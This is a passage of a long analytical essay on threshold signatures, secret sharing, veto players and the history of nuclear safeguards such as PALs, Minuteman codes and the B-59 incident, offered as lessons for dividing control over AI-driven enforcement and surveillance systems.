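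For example, let the message be 2 and the secret key be 7, with arithmetic modulo 33. The ordinary signature is 2⁷ = 128, or 29 modulo 33. Suppose the key is split into three shares, 2, 4 and 1, which add up to 7. The three key-holders separately compute 2² = 4, 2⁴ = 16 and 2¹ = 2. Anyone can multiply these results to get 128, and so the same signature, 29. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work backwards from the results to the shares. This version needs all three people, but cryptographers also have k-of-n versions.

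The result is identical to an ordinary signature, so a machine that accepts signed orders need not be redesigned, but it also hides who signed. NIST notes that some settings require signers to be identifiable, and that a related method, the multi-signature, allows this by combining signatures from people who each keep their own key. Multi-signatures would probably suit AI enforcement better, since a court reviewing a wrongful arrest would want to know which officials had approved it.

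These methods are well understood, though official standards lag behind them. *The FROST Protocol* (Connolly et al., 2024) specifies a signing method that needs only two rounds of messages. In January 2026, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit designs and working code as reference material, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for that September and October. *The FROST Protocol* also states the assumption behind the whole field, that an attacker controls fewer key-holders than the threshold. The proofs start from this assumption, so they cannot show whether it holds in a particular ministry.

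### Simmons's treaty teams and missile officers

Gustavus Simmons worked at Sandia, the laboratory that had developed the permissive action link. In *How to (Really) Share a Secret* (1990), he argued that designers can rarely point to one person or device that deserves complete trust. Usually they can assume only that some parts of a system are trustworthy, without knowing which. He took the two-man rule for nuclear weapons as the model response to this problem and threshold schemes as the rule's natural generalisation, but he thought real organisations needed more than a plain k-of-n rule.

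One of Simmons's examples is a treaty that permits an action only if two members of a Russian team and two members of an American team agree. If each team had four members, a plain 4-of-8 scheme would let four Americans act without any Russians. Simmons instead puts each nationality in a compartment with its own threshold, so that extra Americans cannot replace a missing Russian. One simple way to do this is to make the secret a sum. If the Americans choose 5 and the Russians choose 2, the secret is 7, and each team splits its own number among its members so that any two can recover it. An enforcement system could have separate compartments for judges, legislators and police, so that the police could not get around an unwilling judge by adding another officer.

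Simmons's *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes* describes a very different arrangement. Twelve officers at a missile battery receive their shares in peacetime, but even all twelve together cannot enable a missile. In a crisis their superior sends one more piece of information, after which any two of them can, even if an enemy then destroys the headquarters. If the crisis passes, the superior can withdraw the permission, and the officers again cannot enable a missile. This is an elegant form of predelegation, but it does not restrain the superior, who could have enabled the missiles alone at any time.

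Both arrangements require at least two people to act, but the battery scheme restrains only the officers. The treaty teams restrain two governments because each government picks its own team and neither team can substitute for the other.

In *A Protocol to Set Up Shared Secret Schemes*, Ingemarsson and Simmons (1991) called existing secret-sharing schemes "autocratic" because they relied on one trusted party to choose the secret and hand out the shares. That party could keep a copy of the secret and later use it without anyone's consent. The only exception Ingemarsson and Simmons knew of was a lock that required everyone's agreement. Two people setting up a vault each enter a random number, and the lock adds the numbers digit by digit, ignoring any tens, so neither person knows the combination. For example, 58 and 67 give the combination 15.

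Ingemarsson and Simmons extended this to more flexible rules. Each person first contributes a number to a lock that opens only with all the numbers, then divides their number among colleagues they trust to stand in for them. For example, three bank vice-presidents could turn such a lock into one that any two of them can open, if each divides his number between the other two so that they can replace him only by acting together. Ingemarsson and Simmons called such schemes "democratic". Brandão and colleagues describe modern methods in which the whole key is never in one place, even during setup.

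A government that wanted to bind itself could use such a method to show that it had kept no spare key. But NIST points out that one entity may have deployed every machine in a system with no dealer, so the government would still have to show that it had not set up all the key-holders itself.

A share must also be at least as long as the secret and look random, and Simmons doubted that most people could remember even 12 random characters. Key-holders will therefore carry their shares on a card or device, which the police can confiscate.

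### What extra keys do to mistakes

Requiring a second key makes wrongful orders less likely to be approved, but rightful ones more likely to be blocked. Suppose each key-holder approves a wrongful order 5% of the time and blocks a rightful one 5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The 5% is only illustrative, since measured error rates for human checkers depend on the task.

With one key, a wrongful order gets through 5% of the time and a rightful order is blocked 5% of the time. If two people must both agree and their errors are independent, a wrongful order gets through only when both are wrong, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. But a rightful order fails whenever either of them objects, which happens 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of the time. Under a 2-of-3 rule, a wrongful order needs two or three mistaken approvals. The chance of exactly two is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95, or 0.7125%,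 and the chance of three is 0.0125%, for a total of 0.725%. The chance of blocking a rightful order is also 0.725%, because that takes two or three mistaken refusals.

| Rule | Approves a wrongful order | Blocks a rightful order | Approves a wrongful order if 2% of cases have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One key | 5% | 5% | 6.9% |
| 2-of-2 | 0.25% | 9.75% | 2.2% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.73% | 0.73% | 2.7% |
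| 3-of-5 | 0.12% | 0.12% | 2.1% |

Replacing a single key with a 2-of-3 rule makes both errors about seven times rarer. Adding people without raising the threshold makes abuse more likely. Under a 2-of-10 rule, the requester needs only two mistaken people among ten, and a wrongful order gets through 8.6% of the time, more often than with a single key.

Persistence also helps the requester. If a minister can resubmit a refused order, and the key-holders consider it afresh each time, a 2-of-3 system will probably have approved it by the 96th attempt. At the rate of the Xinjiang platform, which sent out nearly 3,500 names a day, 96 attempts would take about 40 minutes. A refusal therefore has to prevent the requester from resubmitting the order for some time, or the threshold will provide little protection.

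The American economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock described the general trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). When more people must agree to a collective decision, it is less likely to harm someone who never agreed to it, but it takes more time and bargaining. They concluded that the best rule minimizes the total of this expected harm and the effort of deciding, and that it will differ from one kind of decision to another. Decisions that could take away people's basic rights justify a rule closer to unanimity.

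As a rough illustration from the table, requiring both of two key-holders to approve, rather than two of three, prevents another 0.475 wrongful approvals per hundred wrongful orders but blocks another 9.025 orders per hundred rightful ones. If the key-holders see as many wrongful orders as rightful ones, requiring both is worth doing only if a wrongful approval is at least 19 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal. That seems unlikely for a routine address check but is easy to believe for sending someone to an internment camp.

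Buchanan and Tullock's argument assumes, however, that the people who might be harmed are among those whose consent is required. Xinjiang's officers sent 15,683 people to "education and training" in one week without needing the consent of any of them. If five security officials must agree and none of them risks detention, requiring a sixth may add delay without adding much protection.

### When one cause moves every key-holder

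The low error rates for 2-of-3 depend on the key-holders making errors independently. Suppose that in 2% of cases something makes every key-holder approve whatever they receive. A wrongful order then gets through in all of those cases and in 0.725% of the rest, which gives 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.00725, or about 2.7%, nearly four times the earlier figure. Adding keys cannot bring the rate below 2%, even if every key-holder must agree. This is a common-cause failure, in which a single cause defeats several supposedly independent checks.

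In computing, the cause of joint failures is often shared software. NIST gives the example of an attacker who finds a bug in an operating system that all the machines use, and who may then break into every machine as easily as one. Thieves have also deceived or compromised signers together to empty cryptocurrency accounts that required several signatures. Among people, the cause could be a shared superior. For example, the two crews whose votes launch a Minuteman missile both answer to the Air Force. The cause could also be shared information. If three officials decide on an arrest after reading the same AI-written summary, an invented fact in the summary may mislead all three, and their agreement is then hardly better evidence than one signature.

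An average of 2% can also hide whether failures are spread out or clustered. Independent mistakes get through a few at a time, but a common cause could take effect on one day in fifty and let through everything submitted that day. At the Xinjiang platform's volume, this would be a mass round-up with all the required signatures.

NIST's remedy is to give each key-holder different software, suppliers, locations and passwords. For officials, the equivalent would be different employers and sources of information, and careers that do not depend on the same person. NIST adds that designers cannot know in advance how much effort an attack will require, so they cannot be sure that compromising three key-holders is much harder than compromising one.

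This problem gets worse over time. Suppose each key-holder has a 5% chance each year of coming permanently under the leader's control. After ten years, there is a 40% chance that a lone key-holder has been captured and a 35% chance that at least two out of three have. After fourteen years, the 2-of-3 arrangement is more likely to have failed than the single key. Engineers see the same effect in backup systems that nobody repairs.

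NIST recommends regular renewal for machines. Shamir's scheme makes part of this easy. The dealer can draw a new line through the same secret and issue new shares, and a share stolen from the old line can't be combined with a new one to recover the secret. New shares don't help when an official has been captured. Someone has to replace the official, and whoever chooses the replacement gains some of the power that the scheme was supposed to divide.

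### Key-holders who want different things

The calculations so far describe key-holders who try to make the right decision and sometimes fail, whereas political theory mostly concerns people who disagree about what the right decision is or do not care.

The political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player in *Veto Players* (2002) as a person or body whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Whether veto players can agree on a change depends on how far apart their preferences are, not just on how many there are. For example, if surveillance is at 5 on a scale from 0 (none) to 10 (total), veto players who prefer 6 and 9 will both agree to raise it to 6 or 7. Adding a third who prefers 8 changes nothing, because they would accept any increase the other two accept. Tsebelis calls such a player "absorbed". By contrast, a third who prefers 3 would block every increase.

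Absorption resembles common-cause failure, but it doesn't require anyone to make a mistake or be deceived. Three police chiefs from rival agencies may have separate budgets, computers and informants, and may check one another's facts very well. But if all three want more surveillance, they amount to roughly one veto on that question. Diversity can protect a computer system from a shared bug, but to protect against absorption, it would have to include differences in what the key-holders want.

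Madison's design requires each branch to have a motive to resist the others as well as the means. He expected officials to protect the public by defending their own offices, even if they were not especially virtuous. A threshold scheme provides strong means of resistance, because no amount of pressure on two key-holders can produce a signature that requires three, but the motive has to come from the key-holder's position. A judge whose court loses influence whenever the police act without a warrant has a reason to withhold a key share, but a clerk whose promotion depends on the police does not.

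### Vetoes that protect the wrong people

Giving people the power to block a government can also do serious harm, because it protects whatever the government is already doing. Tsebelis found that policy is more stable when more players can veto changes and their preferences are further apart, and an abusive policy can be as stable as a good one. If several bodies must agree to change an existing surveillance programme, its beneficiaries need only one of those bodies on their side to preserve it. Vetoes can also shield wrongdoers, as when a minister who holds a key to the system that investigates bribery refuses to approve an investigation of their own ministry. Shamir described a version of the problem in 1979, warning that giving each member a veto "can paralyze the activities of the group."

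Part of his answer was to choose the numbers carefully. In a k-of-n scheme, n − k + 1 people can block an action by refusing to approve it. With five key-holders, blocking takes three refusals if the threshold is three, two if it is four, and one if it is five. Under 3-of-5, the corrupt minister would need two allies to stop the bribery investigation. A rule that nobody may vote on a case about themselves would also help, though someone would have to enforce it.

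Starting and stopping can also have different thresholds. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, suggest that shutting down some powerful AI systems overseen by a committee might require every stakeholder's agreement, while any one stakeholder might be able to shut down others. They also warn that stakeholders who disagree about whether a system is working properly may shut it down so often that nobody wants to share it. Someone could also extract concessions by threatening to shut down a system that society depends on.

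Suppose three key-holders review a legitimate system every month, and each mistakenly votes to stop it 5% of the time. If any one of them can stop it, the system has a 16% chance of surviving the year. If two must agree, the chance is 92%. But the one-person rule is much better if the leader has captured two of the key-holders, because the remaining one can still stop an abusive system without a second vote.

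A temporary stop would be a reasonable compromise. One key-holder could pause the system for a week, and a second would have to agree to extend it. A missile crew's inhibit command works somewhat like this, since it gives one crew a brief veto that several others can override. The week would give an objecting judge time to make the case in public, and a mistaken or malicious pause would not last long.

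Another option is to make "off" the status quo. The machine would accept orders only while it held a threshold signature dated within the past 30 days. Enough key-holders could then end an abusive programme by declining to sign again, without anyone having to win a vote. The stability of the status quo that Tsebelis describes would favour the people under surveillance. Officials would have to assemble a coalition every month, and they would presumably complain, sometimes rightly, that a legislature in recess or an unrelated dispute had switched off a system that catches murderers. Occasional gaps still seem acceptable for a system that tracks an entire population, but they would not be for one that dispatches ambulances or finds missing children.

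Critch and Krueger recommend that only highly secure and trustworthy institutions have the power to shut down such systems, and that someone be able to revoke that power if an institution appears to abuse it. This would deal with blackmail. But if a leader can revoke a judge's stop key on suspicion of abuse, the leader could also revoke it as soon as the judge uses it.

### Who appoints the key-holders

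A cryptographer designing a threshold scheme starts with a list of the groups entitled to act. In *Geometric Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons calls this list the concurrence scheme and treats it as part of the specification. The proof shows that the groups on the list, and no others, can recover the secret. It doesn't cover who wrote the list or who can amend it.

NIST asks who decides who the participants are and who enforces that decision. It describes the Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many participants. If a network lets anyone join, an attacker can create enough false members to meet any threshold. A head of government has less need for false identities because real people will accept appointment as participants.

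Replacing even one key-holder with a loyal appointee, who approves everything the leader wants, makes a large difference. In the 2-of-3 system that approved 0.73% of wrongful orders, a wrongful order would then need a mistake from only one of the other two key-holders, so it would get through 9.75% of the time. That is almost twice the rate for a single honest key-holder. With two loyal appointees, every wrongful order the leader wants would get through.

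Madison treated appointment as a main part of the separation of powers. In *Federalist No. 51* he wrote that the members of each branch should have "as little agency as possible" in appointing the members of the others, and should depend on the others as little as possible for their pay. He allowed an exception for judges because they need special qualifications and because he thought life tenure would soon destroy their "sense of dependence" on whoever had appointed them. By this standard, a key-holder appointed by the president may be tolerably independent, but only if the president cannot dismiss them at will.

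Rules about tenure need enforcing too. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics for work on designing institutions, discussed this problem in his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* People may cheat, though designers usually assume they will follow the rules, and the officials who are supposed to stop them may take bribes. A second set of guardians can watch the first, and a third the second, but this could go on forever. The guardians could instead watch one another in a circle, which is close to what Madison had in mind. Hurwicz thought the chain might also end with people who enforce the rules because they believe in them.

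Cryptography can make it harder to bypass the people who hold shares of a secret, but it cannot ensure that the right people keep holding them. Suppose one holder in a 2-of-3 scheme refuses an unlawful order. If the leader has kept the secret, or can persuade the other two holders to recover it, a technician can draw a new line through the same secret and issue new shares, including one for a more compliant official. The technician then changes the threshold to 3-of-3, which makes the arrangement look stricter. All of this is consistent with Shamir's proofs, yet the refuser's old share no longer works with the new ones.

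## Incidents involving nuclear locks and two-person rules

Until 1977, the crews of America's land-based nuclear missiles could get past their coded lock without receiving a code from anyone, because the command that ran the missiles had left it open. In most known failures of nuclear control, people with legitimate access to a safeguard similarly switched it off, skipped it or were slow to install it. The evidence ranges from Air Force manuals to the memories of elderly sailors, and the most famous case of a safeguard working is one of the least certain.

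### The eight zeros

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in the early 1970s and later became a nuclear policy researcher. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defense secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, about the locks on these missiles. McNamara replied that he had personally made sure the Air Force installed them. Blair told him that Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, had installed the locks and then set all their codes to zeros. McNamara said he was "absolutely shocked and outraged." In Blair's view, SAC worried less about an unauthorised launch than about the locks delaying an authorised one.

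After the story resurfaced in the press in 2013, the House Armed Services Committee asked the military whether it was true. The military answered that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'*. According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the military added that a crew must first enable a missile and then command it to launch, using codes that the launch control centres do not store.

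Blair (2015) replied by citing the Air Force's manuals. The manual in force in June 1973 shows a panel with eight thumbwheels, set "under normal conditions" to 00000000. To unlock the missiles, a crew member turned a switch 45 degrees to the right, and the panel supplied the code on the wheels. The launch checklist had no step for entering a different code. The March 1978 manual gives the normal setting as P7P7P7P7P7P7 and adds a step, 16A, in which the crew inserts an unlock code before turning the switch.

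The manuals are good evidence because the Air Force wrote them decades before the dispute. They leave a little doubt, since "under normal conditions" might allow for another setting in wartime. Blair answers it with his own memory of the procedure and the absence of the step from the checklist. SAC's declassified official history for 1977 largely settles the matter. It describes a project to remove the enable code from the launch control centres, so the code must have been there before. The reply to Congress seems accurate about the system since 1977 and seriously misleading about the years before it.

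The security researcher Steven Bellovin disputed a different part of the story in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004). He pointed out that this lock belonged to the missile and was not a PAL, so the zeros are not evidence that the PALs in Europe were open.

Some real PALs were left unlocked, however. Blair (2014), in *Mad Fiction*, a review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, explains that PALs protected SAC's bombs in storage. When crews loaded the bombs onto aircraft on alert, they zeroed the PALs, which turned off the locks inside the bombs, and relied on a coded switch that controlled the bomb bay.

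### A lock that let one officer sleep

SAC replaced the zeros because it wanted to save money by employing fewer missile crews, not because it had become more worried about rogue officers. The remaining crews would be on duty more often, so SAC decided to let one of the two officers nap during a shift, although the two-person rule required both to be awake. According to Blair, crews had been sleeping on duty for years, and the Air Force had ignored it.

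To allow the naps officially, SAC needed a technical substitute for a second person keeping watch. Its Rivet Save programme removed the enable code from each centre, ending the centre's "independent launch capability". A new panel could unlock the missiles only with a code sent in the launch order.

The new lock gave much better protection against a conspiracy. Before 1977, two officers who agreed to launch already had the enable code. They normally needed a vote from another crew, but Blair writes that one crew's vote could launch all fifty missiles in a squadron after a timer of at least thirty minutes ran out, unless another crew vetoed it. That veto required somebody in another centre to be awake. After 1977, two conspirators needed outside help to unlock anything. A second officer is still better than a lock at noticing a misread message or a colleague's breakdown, but that officer could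 now be asleep for part of each shift.

Blair had been urging the Air Force to activate the locks since he left it in 1974, and in 1977 he co-wrote an article about terrorists seizing a launch centre. Bellovin credits the article with prompting a swift official response. But SAC's history attributes the change to the staffing plan, and new panels for a thousand missiles probably took more than a few months to design and install. The article is therefore unlikely to have caused the change by itself, although Blair's earlier letters may have helped.

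McNamara had the authority to order the locks and to dismiss anyone who disabled them, yet he apparently believed for some forty years that they had worked. A court overseeing an AI enforcement system would usually have less access than a defense secretary. To check an agency's claim that every search needs two approvals, the court would need someone to attempt a search with only one and see whether the system blocks it.

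### Malmstrom and Vandenberg in October 1962

The first Minuteman missiles became operational during the Cuban missile crisis. The Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan found that officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had modified their missiles so they could launch them immediately, without authorisation from Washington. During an investigation after the crisis, someone altered the evidence to keep higher authorities from finding out about the modification.

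*Military `bypassed JFK' in Cuba crisis*, Connor's article in *The Independent*, reported these findings from a conference talk that Sagan gave shortly before publishing a book on the subject. It is a journalist's summary of a scholar's research, so it is weaker evidence than the manuals in the eight-zeros case. The officers presumably wanted their new missiles to be usable if a war began, and nothing in the article suggests that they wanted to start one. The cover-up also did lasting harm, because commanders who never heard of the modification could not prevent the next one.

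SAC had secretly put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California. The tenth, an Atlas without a warhead, was already scheduled for a test flight. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account of how the base launched it at four in the morning on October 26, without further orders from political leaders in Washington. Nobody needed to break a rule to launch it. According to Connor, no one in the responsible organisations had considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.

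Officials had approved the flight before the crisis, and no procedure required anyone to approve it again. AI enforcement would be prone to the same mistake if key-holders approved whole categories of suspects in advance. A judge might allow the police to track people near government buildings after a bomb threat, and a year later the police might still be using that approval to track protesters who gathered there.

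### Weapons that waited for their locks

When the missile crisis began, four months after Kennedy's order, the Jupiter missiles in Turkey still had no PALs. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone launch them without the president's explicit permission. Carrying out the order could have meant American soldiers attacking an ally's equipment during a confrontation with the Soviet Union.

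The defense secretary discovered the gaps in PAL coverage in 1974 because two NATO members, evidently Greece and Turkey, were fighting. Some of the two countries' commanders wanted to get hold of the unlocked weapons. Stein and Feaver's *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* estimates that mechanical locks still guarded about half of the weapons in Europe in 1981. These are retrospective accounts by scholars and former officials, so the exact dates and proportions are less certain than the general delay.

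### Predelegation as a lawful exception

A president can also waive the need for presidential consent in advance, which is called predelegation. In May 1957, Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons when "the urgency of time and circumstances" left no chance to obtain a decision from him or a successor. He wrote parts of the instructions himself and asked his defense secretary to make sure that all the commanders understood the limits on their authority. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held such authority at various times between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. Declassified documents support much of this account.

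Advance instructions were meant for a surprise attack on Washington, which could have killed the president and cut off the forces. The constitutional line of succession might then have been too slow to produce a replacement who knew the war plans. Such instructions are also lawful and take little time or money to issue, and the president can narrow or revoke them.

But the commanders' understanding of their authority could differ from the president's. General Curtis LeMay, who led the Strategic Air Command (SAC) for most of the 1950s, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw Soviet planes massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. Kennedy's advisers later recommended ending Eisenhower's delegation of authority to commanders. According to Blair, Kennedy worried that overruling Eisenhower would hurt his standing with the military, and he neither signed new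 letters of authority nor revoked the old ones. General Thomas Power, who ran SAC during the Cuban crisis, was certain that he could order an attack if he lost contact with the president. Some of Power's colleagues considered him unstable. During the crisis, Kennedy and Power may have disagreed about whose consent a nuclear attack required.

The instructions also went well beyond defending American airspace. In 1968, Lyndon Johnson's advisers reviewed a plan called Furtherance. If the president was dead or missing, the plan provided in some circumstances for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. The advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two countries, and a non-nuclear response to a conventional attack.

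The government should have published these delegations in the *Federal Register*, its official journal, but never did. In 1976 it reportedly planned to revoke some or all of them, and the public does not know whether any remain. An AI enforcement system could have the same weakness if one official could write its emergency exceptions in secret. The other key-holders might not learn for years that the police could act without their keys.

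### Stolen codes and forged orders

Christopher Cooke, a deputy commander on a Titan II missile crew, gave the Soviet Union launch codes and information about attack plans. Blair explains that other American nuclear forces used the same codes, so the damage went beyond the Titan force. Cooke also revealed a "flag word" that appeared in every message ordering an attack. Soviet listeners could have used it to recognise an order before American crews had finished authenticating it. This was a common-cause failure, in which one officer's betrayal weakened the whole force until the military changed the word.

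In the 1990s, a secret Pentagon investigation found that hackers might be able to take over a radio station that transmitted launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy changed its procedures so that crews would no longer immediately carry out an unexpected order. The Air Force did not do the same for Minuteman crews, because a surprise attack might destroy their missiles while they paused. Blair's account of both cases is secondary, but the difference between the services makes sense, because a submarine can wait underwater while its crew looks for confirmation, whereas a missile in a silo is a fixed target.

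### Sleeping crews and shared answers

Launch crews spend long shifts preparing for an order that has never come. The National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* study quotes a 1963 article on the Air Force's difficulty in choosing these crews. The Air Force wanted intelligent, stable officers, but the more intelligent they were, the sooner the routine would bore them.

Rivet Save allowed one officer to sleep, but later rules require both to be awake whenever the launch centre's blast door is open, so that nobody can walk in on a single sleeping or distracted officer. In April 2013 a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota deliberately left the door open while one officer slept, and in May a crew at Malmstrom did the same. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing the Associated Press, reports that the Air Force punished both officers in each crew. The general in charge blamed poor discipline,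 not poor training.

The Air Force said the missiles' security was never compromised, which is believable because an intruder in 2013 would not have found an enable code in the room. The case also shows how safeguards can weaken one after another. The Air Force had relaxed the two-person rule because it had the new lock and the closed door, and some crews later stopped closing the door.

In 2014, investigators looking into drug use among missile officers found that 34 of them had cheated on their monthly certification exams. *Cheating, Drugs, and the Nuclear Codes*, a short history by the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that 92 eventually lost their certification. The two-person rule depends on each officer being able to recognise a wrong step by the other. Two officers who have copied the same answers may both miss it, and the problem will not show in their certificates.

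Such lapses are fairly common. Blair cites a list, released under the Freedom of Information Act, of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons from 2009 to 2013, or about 300 a year. The incidents range from faulty handling equipment to deliberate violations of safety rules, so the total is a poor measure of how often anyone came close to an unauthorised launch. It does suggest that a safeguard has to tolerate frequent small failures.

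### The third officer on submarine B-59

On October 27, 1962, American ships and aircraft were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59 near Cuba. It was one of four diesel submarines on the mission, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The Americans dropped small explosive charges to signal it to surface. Inside, the temperature was above 45°C, carbon dioxide had reached dangerous levels, and men were fainting. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow.

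In the popular version, three officers had to agree before the submarine could fire its nuclear torpedo. Two were in favour, but Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, refused. *Papers*, a Lawrence Journal-World report from a 2002 conference on the crisis, credits only a third officer's intervention with stopping the attack. It quotes Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, who said that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world."

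Witnesses describe the incident differently. In the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov (USSR Submarine B-59)*, Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team, mentions no vote or refusal. He recalls an unusually powerful explosion, after which Savitsky shouted that the war might already have started and ordered the torpedo made ready. Savitsky then calmed down, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and decided to surface.

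In the account of Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, the crisis came after B-59 had surfaced. His account, which the National Security Archive published in 2022, says that aircraft dazzled Savitsky with searchlights and fired close by. Savitsky believed he was under attack and called for an urgent dive and the nuclear torpedo, but he could not get below at once because a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

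Arkhipov is the most reticent about his own role. In *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations* (1997), he describes the searchlights and gunfire, and says that a commander could have dived by instinct and assumed that war had begun. He does not mention an order to prepare the nuclear torpedo, or any part he played in stopping one.

Orlov and Ketov may have been describing two separate moments. The historian Serhii Plokhy has used memoirs by the submarine's navigator and one of its torpedo officers. According to Peace News's summary, both men recalled that Savitsky ordered the torpedo prepared but changed his mind before surfacing, and that the searchlights came later. Neither these men nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the conning tower. The commanders' draft report from December 1962 does not mention any incident on B-59, possibly because they wanted to hide it. The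 historian Sergey Radchenko points out that the story depends on oral testimony and that documents Russia declassified in 2022 do not mention it.

Even the firing rules are in dispute. Savranskaya, whose *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines* (2005) drew on interviews with the submariners, has since said that two other officers would have had to confirm the captain's order. Arms Control Wonk's *Another Book on the Cuban Missile Crisis* notes that Plokhy does not confirm the three-way vote. Drent's *Confrontation in the Sargasso Sea* (2003) compares two books. According to one, only a special order from the defence minister could release the torpedo, but according to the other, a captain could use it if the Americans attacked. The National Security Archive (2012) likewise reports oral instructions to fire if an American attack holed the hull. If that is right, the captains had a form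 of predelegation.

Savitsky probably ordered the torpedo prepared, since several crew members remembered it, and Arkhipov probably helped calm him. It is much less certain that Arkhipov had a formal veto, but he was in a good position to object even without one. He had the same rank as Savitsky and belonged to the brigade's staff, so Savitsky could not easily order him to be quiet. If Ketov was right, Arkhipov also saw from the tower what the Americans were doing, while Savitsky was dazzled. The case supports having a second officer with independent standing and a clear view of events, but it is weak evidence for any particular number of keys.

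### Why the safeguards gave way

| Case | What happened to the safeguard | Main cause | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minuteman code before 1977 | Crews already had it | Readiness preferred to restraint | Strong: manuals and SAC's history |
| Malmstrom, 1962 | Officers bypassed it | Readiness, then secrecy from superiors | Moderate: press report of Sagan's research |
| PALs in Europe | They arrived years late | Readiness and slow installation | Moderate: later accounts |
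| Predelegation | The president waived it | Lawful exception | Strong: declassified documents |
| Open blast doors, 2013 | Crews ignored it | Convenience | Strong: the Air Force punished the crews |
| Exam cheating, 2014 | Officers faked their competence | Convenience | Strong: official investigation |
| B-59, 1962 | It may have worked | Not applicable | Weak to moderate: late and conflicting memories |

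The demand for readiness is the hardest of these causes to remove because the people who weaken the safeguard think they are doing their job. SAC had to make sure that missiles would launch on command. A forgotten code could have caused a failure that everyone would notice, while an open lock caused no visible trouble. Police officers would face a similar imbalance, since a missed suspect may make the news and an unnecessary search usually does not.

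An article in War on the Rocks argues that American safeguards concentrate on the period before the president authorises nuclear use, and that unauthorised launches become more likely after a first limited strike. Commanders need flexibility at that point, which is also when political leaders most want tight control.

Secrecy makes other failures last longer. In 1962, the Air Force assured the public that the Minuteman was safe while its manual warned crews about an alarm that meant roughly half the conditions for a launch had been met. One more error or malfunction could then begin a countdown. According to Blair, the last resort was to park a truck on the silo lid, hoping it would fall in and crush the missile when the lid opened. Civilian officials responsible for the war plan could not examine the president's book of attack options until Caspar Weinberger, Ronald Reagan's defense secretary,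 insisted. An outside inspector with access to the manuals might have quickly found the code of eight zeros.

### What a clean record can prove

Defenders of these arrangements can point out that no unauthorised nuclear detonation is publicly known to have occurred in any country since the first weapons in 1945. Blair, a severe critic, partly credits the engineers and weapons handlers with preventing accidental detonations. Tom Collina, of the disarmament group Ploughshares Fund, attributes the narrow escapes of 1962 mainly to luck.

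Eighty years without an unauthorised nuclear detonation does not establish that the weapons have been well controlled, because such an event would be rare even under fairly poor control. If the chance of one were 1% a year, the world would still have a 45% chance of getting through eighty years without any. At 0.1% a year, that chance would be 92%, so the record is only about twice as likely under the lower rate. The difference still matters for the future, because the chance of at least one such detonation in the next eighty years would be about 55% at the higher rate and 8% at the lower.

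Blair cites a document, which Schlosser obtained, listing at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. Of these incidents, 32 were serious accidents. None produced a full nuclear explosion, but even if each serious accident had carried a 5% chance of one, there would have been a 19% chance of no such explosion in all 32.

These accidents were also poor tests of coded locks. A crash or fire tests the parts that prevent accidental detonation, whereas a coded lock is really tested only when someone tries to use a weapon without permission. The public does not know how often anyone has tried, so the clean record cannot show how many attempts the locks have stopped, if any.

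## Political crises over who holds the keys

There is no public case of a coded lock or a second key stopping a national leader from using a nuclear weapon. That alone proves little, because leaders have rarely wanted to use one. A few crises are more informative because they separated three forms of control that usually go together: whose consent the law requires, who has the codes, and who physically holds the weapons.

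### Why the president holds the only key

The US president's sole authority over nuclear weapons began as a way to restrain generals. The secretary of war and the Army chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive for the atomic bombing of Japan, which provided for more bombs as soon as they were ready. After Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the military planned to use a third bomb on August 19. *A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025) describes how Truman then told military leaders not to use another without his explicit approval. In 1948 the National Security Council made it policy that the decision to use nuclear weapons belonged to the president. According to a record quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that he could see no logical reason for the president to have this authority, and that "history had given him this power."

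Blair (2020) notes in *Loose cannons* that the president's advisers, including the defense secretary, have no formal role in confirming an order. According to War on the Rocks, many other nuclear states give an important role to a defense minister or the head of the general staff, though the details are often unclear.

The main legal limit on the president is that officers must refuse an illegal order, but few of them could recognise one. A missile crew underground knows almost nothing about why an order has come, and officers presume that orders received through the proper channels are lawful. The task of recognising an illegal order therefore falls to the staff of the command centre that takes the president's call and to the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces. General Robert Kehler, who once held that post, told the Federation of American Scientists that an officer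 who received an unexplained order should ask the president for more information rather than say "no". Kehler thought it theoretically possible but implausible that these officers would simply comply.

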